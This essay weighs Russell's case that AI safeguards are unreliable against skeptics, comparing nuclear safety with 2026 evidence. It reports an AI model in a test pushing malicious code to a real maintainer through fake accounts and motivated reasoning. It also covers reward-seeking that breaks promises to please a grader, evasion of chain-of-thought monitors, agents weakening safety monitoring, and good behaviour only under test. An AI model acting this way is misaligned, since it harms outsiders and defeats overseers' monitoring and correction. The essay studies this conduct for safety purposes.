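Fermi's theory had gaps too, and ordinary engineering practice compensated for one of them. In 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, lost power within hours of starting up because fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. The physicists hadn't foreseen this, but engineers from the chemical company DuPont had insisted on room for about 500 more fuel tubes than the 1,500 in the original design, in case of unforeseen problems. The extra fuel was enough to overcome the effect of the xenon.

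At Chernobyl in 1986, a safeguard helped cause the explosion. The control rods had graphite sections that briefly added reactivity at the bottom of the core as the rods went in. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged. Soviet specialists had seen the effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody properly warned the operators.

Nuclear regulators also put numbers on the risk they will tolerate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious core damage, and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. Analysts estimate these risks by working out which combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors would cause an accident, and how likely each combination is. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, five cores have melted in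 about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one in every 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the benchmark for core damage.

Russell wants limits of this sort for AI. Commenting on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, he asked companies to prove that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, a figure he compared to the requirements for reactors. It is 10,000 times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage. A stricter limit is reasonable because losing control of AI could harm everyone, whereas a damaged core can stay inside its containment building. The harder problem is that companies couldn't show they had met even the looser limit, because nobody has failure rates for an AI system's aims like those analysts have for sticking valves.

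The comparison also leaves out Russell's main worry about AI, since a reactor doesn't plan or look for ways around its control rods. In other respects, it favours the skeptics, because reactor safety improved a great deal through accidents and repair. After Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, the American industry set up an institute to inspect plants and share the lessons of failures among operators.

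Pinker goes further, arguing that fear of nuclear power did more harm than the accidents. He told Russell that Three Mile Island killed no one, that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation, and that even Chernobyl killed a fraction of the number who die every day from burning fossil fuels. He thinks the catastrophe is that other countries didn't build reactors as France did. Russell praises France's cheap nuclear electricity but blames the industry's decline on its own neglect of the risks. Pinker's figures are a good argument against exaggerating a danger whose victims we can count, but they can't show that people are exaggerating the danger of an accident that hasn't happened yet.

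### Can people survive the first serious failure?

Everyone in this dispute expects AI systems to fail sometimes. Ordinary engineering practice copes with failure as long as people can work out afterward what went wrong and still have the power to change the system. Bengio warned in the 2019 exchange that both conditions get harder to meet as machines become more powerful, because mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

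Whether a success rate is good enough depends heavily on the stakes. Bengio thought a 99.9 percent chance of success might satisfy LeCun but not Russell. He meant a single chance of solving the whole problem. If each powerful new system carried a separate 0.1 percent risk of an irreversible disaster, a hundred such systems would carry a combined risk of about 9.5 percent. Airlines don't accept a 0.1 percent risk of a crash per flight, even though they can learn from crashes. With roughly 100,000 commercial flights a day, that risk would mean about a hundred crashes daily.

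The skeptics' best answer is that small failures will come first. Russell expects early warnings too, and people could at least survive and study the AI incidents of 2026. But a warning is useful only if fixing the small failure also prevents the large one. Unlike a bridge, which carries its load the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, a machine that can tell when people are testing it might behave well until they stop. Engineers would then be correcting only the faults that appeared during testing.

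### Does commerce reward safety?

Russell lists economic incentives among his reasons for hope. On page 179 of *Human Compatible*, he argues that customers will avoid a robot that might cook the cat and will want systems that defer to them and learn their preferences. Self-driving cars fit this pattern. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and a little over a year later its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

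Russell warns that companies and countries racing to build human-level AI may cut corners on safety. He had already told Quanta Magazine that he didn't know whether values good enough for a household robot would keep more intelligent systems well behaved. Customers can punish a company whose robot cooks the cat, but they can't easily judge whether the same methods will control a much more capable machine.

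It also matters who suffers the harm. In the 2020 conversation, Pinker listed brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter among the things carmakers install besides an engine. Drivers want brakes for their own protection, but a catalytic converter mostly protects other people from the exhaust, and American carmakers began fitting it widely in the 1975 models to meet federal pollution limits. Pinker made the same point about fossil fuels, saying that "no one has had to pay for the external damage they do". Losing control of a powerful AI system would be external damage on the largest scale, because careful companies and their customers would suffer along with the careless one. The market therefore gives companies much less reason to prevent it than to prevent a household robot from harming the cat.

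Pinker can reply that regulation is part of the safety culture he is defending, and his accident statistics come from societies that regulated factories and cars. But then his forecast depends on governments acting in time. Fortune (2026) cites estimates that American spending on AI infrastructure and equipment will exceed $600 billion in 2026, and reports Russell's view that regulators have not yet matched the companies' aggressiveness with restraint. Russell says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to stop, but only if everyone else does. He says a company that held back its next system until it had solved the control problem would go out of business. He also says the head of one leading AI company told him that governments won't step in until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl,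 and that this executive regards such a disaster as the best case.

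## What has happened when developers built safeguards into AI?

When Russell wrote in 2019 that nobody knew how to make safeguards work, hardly any AI systems acted on their own, so there was little evidence for testing his claim. Companies now sell agents that work for hours with little supervision, and they try to train these agents to behave safely. The agents are much weaker than the machines Russell worries about, so they should be easier to make safe. If developers can't reliably make even these agents safe, his premise holds for now. Skeptics who point to success with them still have to show that the same methods will work on stronger machines.

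### What developers now promise

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, which is the reverse of the coffee robot's priorities. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody yet knows how well a model trained on it would comply. The company wants a revised version to guide development from 2027.

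Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further on November 30. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web, in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026), reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, as Russell wants. But the measure they suggest, perplexity, tracks a model's capability and not its safeguards. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

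Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He shared his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it as the measure would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. That would be a bad result for a safety measure, because reinforcement learning can give a model the wrong aims.

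### Do models learn the aim or the grader?

In reinforcement learning, a safeguard term like the one LeCun proposed is one more thing the grader scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model trained this way learns to work out what its grader will reward and then does that, regardless of what its developers intended. The paper calls this reward-seeking.

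Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a well-meaning model whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers want. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

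The researchers did this with an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that cared most about its developers' wishes would have moved in the opposite direction. Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the late version's odds of breaking a promise by about 68, from 0.09 ÷ 0.91 to 0.87 ÷ 0.13. The same belief multiplied the early version's odds by about 2.

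The pattern extended to harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. When two of those other authorities disagreed, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to anyone in authority.

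Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and the versions they used had received no safety training. Their result therefore shows a tendency that safety training would have to overcome, rather than a safeguard failing. They suspect that overcoming it will be difficult. Safety training also relies on a grader, so a reward-seeker may learn what the grader checks for and score as well as a model with the right aims.

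*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect more of this. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model gets 10,000 rounds of practice. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets about 1,000 rounds of reinforcement if there are 10 kinds, and about 100 if there are 100 kinds. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000 rounds in both cases. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simpler model, reaches a similar conclusion and finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very unlikely.

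This prediction counts against LeCun's plan to add terms as unforeseen behaviour appears, because each addition makes the training more varied. But the prediction comes from simplified mathematics, and the o3 experiment didn't test it by varying the range of tasks.

### An attack during a safety test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 instead targeted a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a software project they maintained and created fake accounts to pressure them into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

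Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs during cyber testing by the UK AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and that the model ran without the protections against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set the tasks up incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive ideas.

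Without those outside safeguards, much depended on what Anthropic had trained into the model. AISI had expected that training to be enough. It explained afterward that, for models with alignment training, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary", referring to instructions to avoid manipulating people.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with simulated tools to find out what would have stopped it. On long jobs, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was live. They either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

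After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also included a section stating DO NOT ATTACK, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

Pinker expects that a machine clever enough to be dangerous will also understand what people mean. Mythos 5 could tell the researchers what was wrong with the attack, but it attacked anyway. This is close to Russell's point that knowing that people object to something doesn't make a machine avoid it. A single plain order prevented most of the attacks, which partly supports the skeptics. But somebody has to foresee a harm to forbid it, and the order still failed 12 percent of the time, which is too often for a safeguard.

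Mythos 5's behaviour might be excusable if it had good reason to think the maintainer was part of the exercise. It often wrote that the maintainer was in its chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the problem.

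The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training put too much weight on completing tasks, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Did newer models behave better?

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, again with their protections against hacking turned off. It recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

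| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's attack rate fell sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's rose with each model. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the reasons for not attacking in its chain of thought were mostly practical obstacles, such as trouble setting up an attack. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also held back mainly for practical reasons. Such obstacles stop being a safeguard as models become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the task, yet they attacked more often than GPT-5.5.

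OpenAI reports that in its own alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra broke such rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be true, since AISI looked at one kind of misconduct in one kind of exercise. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra also correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

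Anthropic's improvement is hard to interpret for a related reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2 percent of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. The later models may have better aims, or they may be better at recognising when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

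The kind of reward-seeker Højmark and colleagues describe would produce the same numbers, because it would behave well whenever it thought a grader was looking for good behaviour. Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing about a real person.

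### How reliable are the monitors?

If developers can't fully trust a model's aims, they can watch what it does. But the July incident suggests that bad aims can also weaken this monitoring. According to an Anthropic analysis cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm in a similar incident, also involving Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. OpenAI found that models like GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read the chain of thought, though mostly in tests where it had instructed them to try. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

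Reading a model's internal activity instead of what it writes might avoid this problem. In Anthropic's "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey describes tools that translate this activity into text. The company already runs monitors based on these tools on its products, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has also shifted its effort from explaining neural networks completely, which has proven difficult, to safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

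The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by Bengio, likewise finds that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. For example, users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. This is a failure to prevent misuse, which is a different problem from a model attacking someone on its own initiative. The review suggests layering several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

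How much layering safeguards helps depends on whether the layers fail for the same reasons. If training fails to prevent 10 percent of attacks and a monitor independently misses 10 percent of those, 1 percent get through. But if the false reasoning that leads a model to attack also misleads the monitor, close to 10 percent could get through.

### Is this ordinary engineering at work?

This record offers the skeptics a good deal of support. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, and the institute published a report a week later. It no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, as it recounts in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It later discovered a fourth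 case that the search had missed, widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as serious.

Much of this is what LeCun said engineers would do. Disconnecting a test from the internet didn't require writing a perfect objective or solving alignment, and the approach fits the view of AI as normal technology. AISI was studying what the models would attempt with some protections turned off, so the attack rates don't describe a product with all its safeguards in place.

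Russell's side can answer that capable teams wanted these models to respect limits and did not reliably get what they wanted. Even AISI, whose job is to test models, overestimated what alignment training would do. Cutting off internet access is a sound fix for a test, but many customers buy agents to work on live systems. The safety of those agents depends heavily on trained-in safeguards and monitors, which developers can't yet show to be reliable. With evidence like this, it would be hard to meet Altman and Brockman's requirement to show adequate safeguards, and harder still to meet the numerical risk limits that Russell wants to adopt from the nuclear power industry.

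The evidence favours Russell on the premise itself. Developers can make many failures rarer, but they can't yet make safeguards reliable, even for systems that people can still catch and correct. Their methods might improve before machines become superintelligent, and the incidents of 2026 gave developers the kind of early warning that both Russell and the skeptics expected. Anthropic's later models would be the skeptics' best evidence that such warnings lead to real repairs, if someone could show that the models behave as well when they don't suspect a test.
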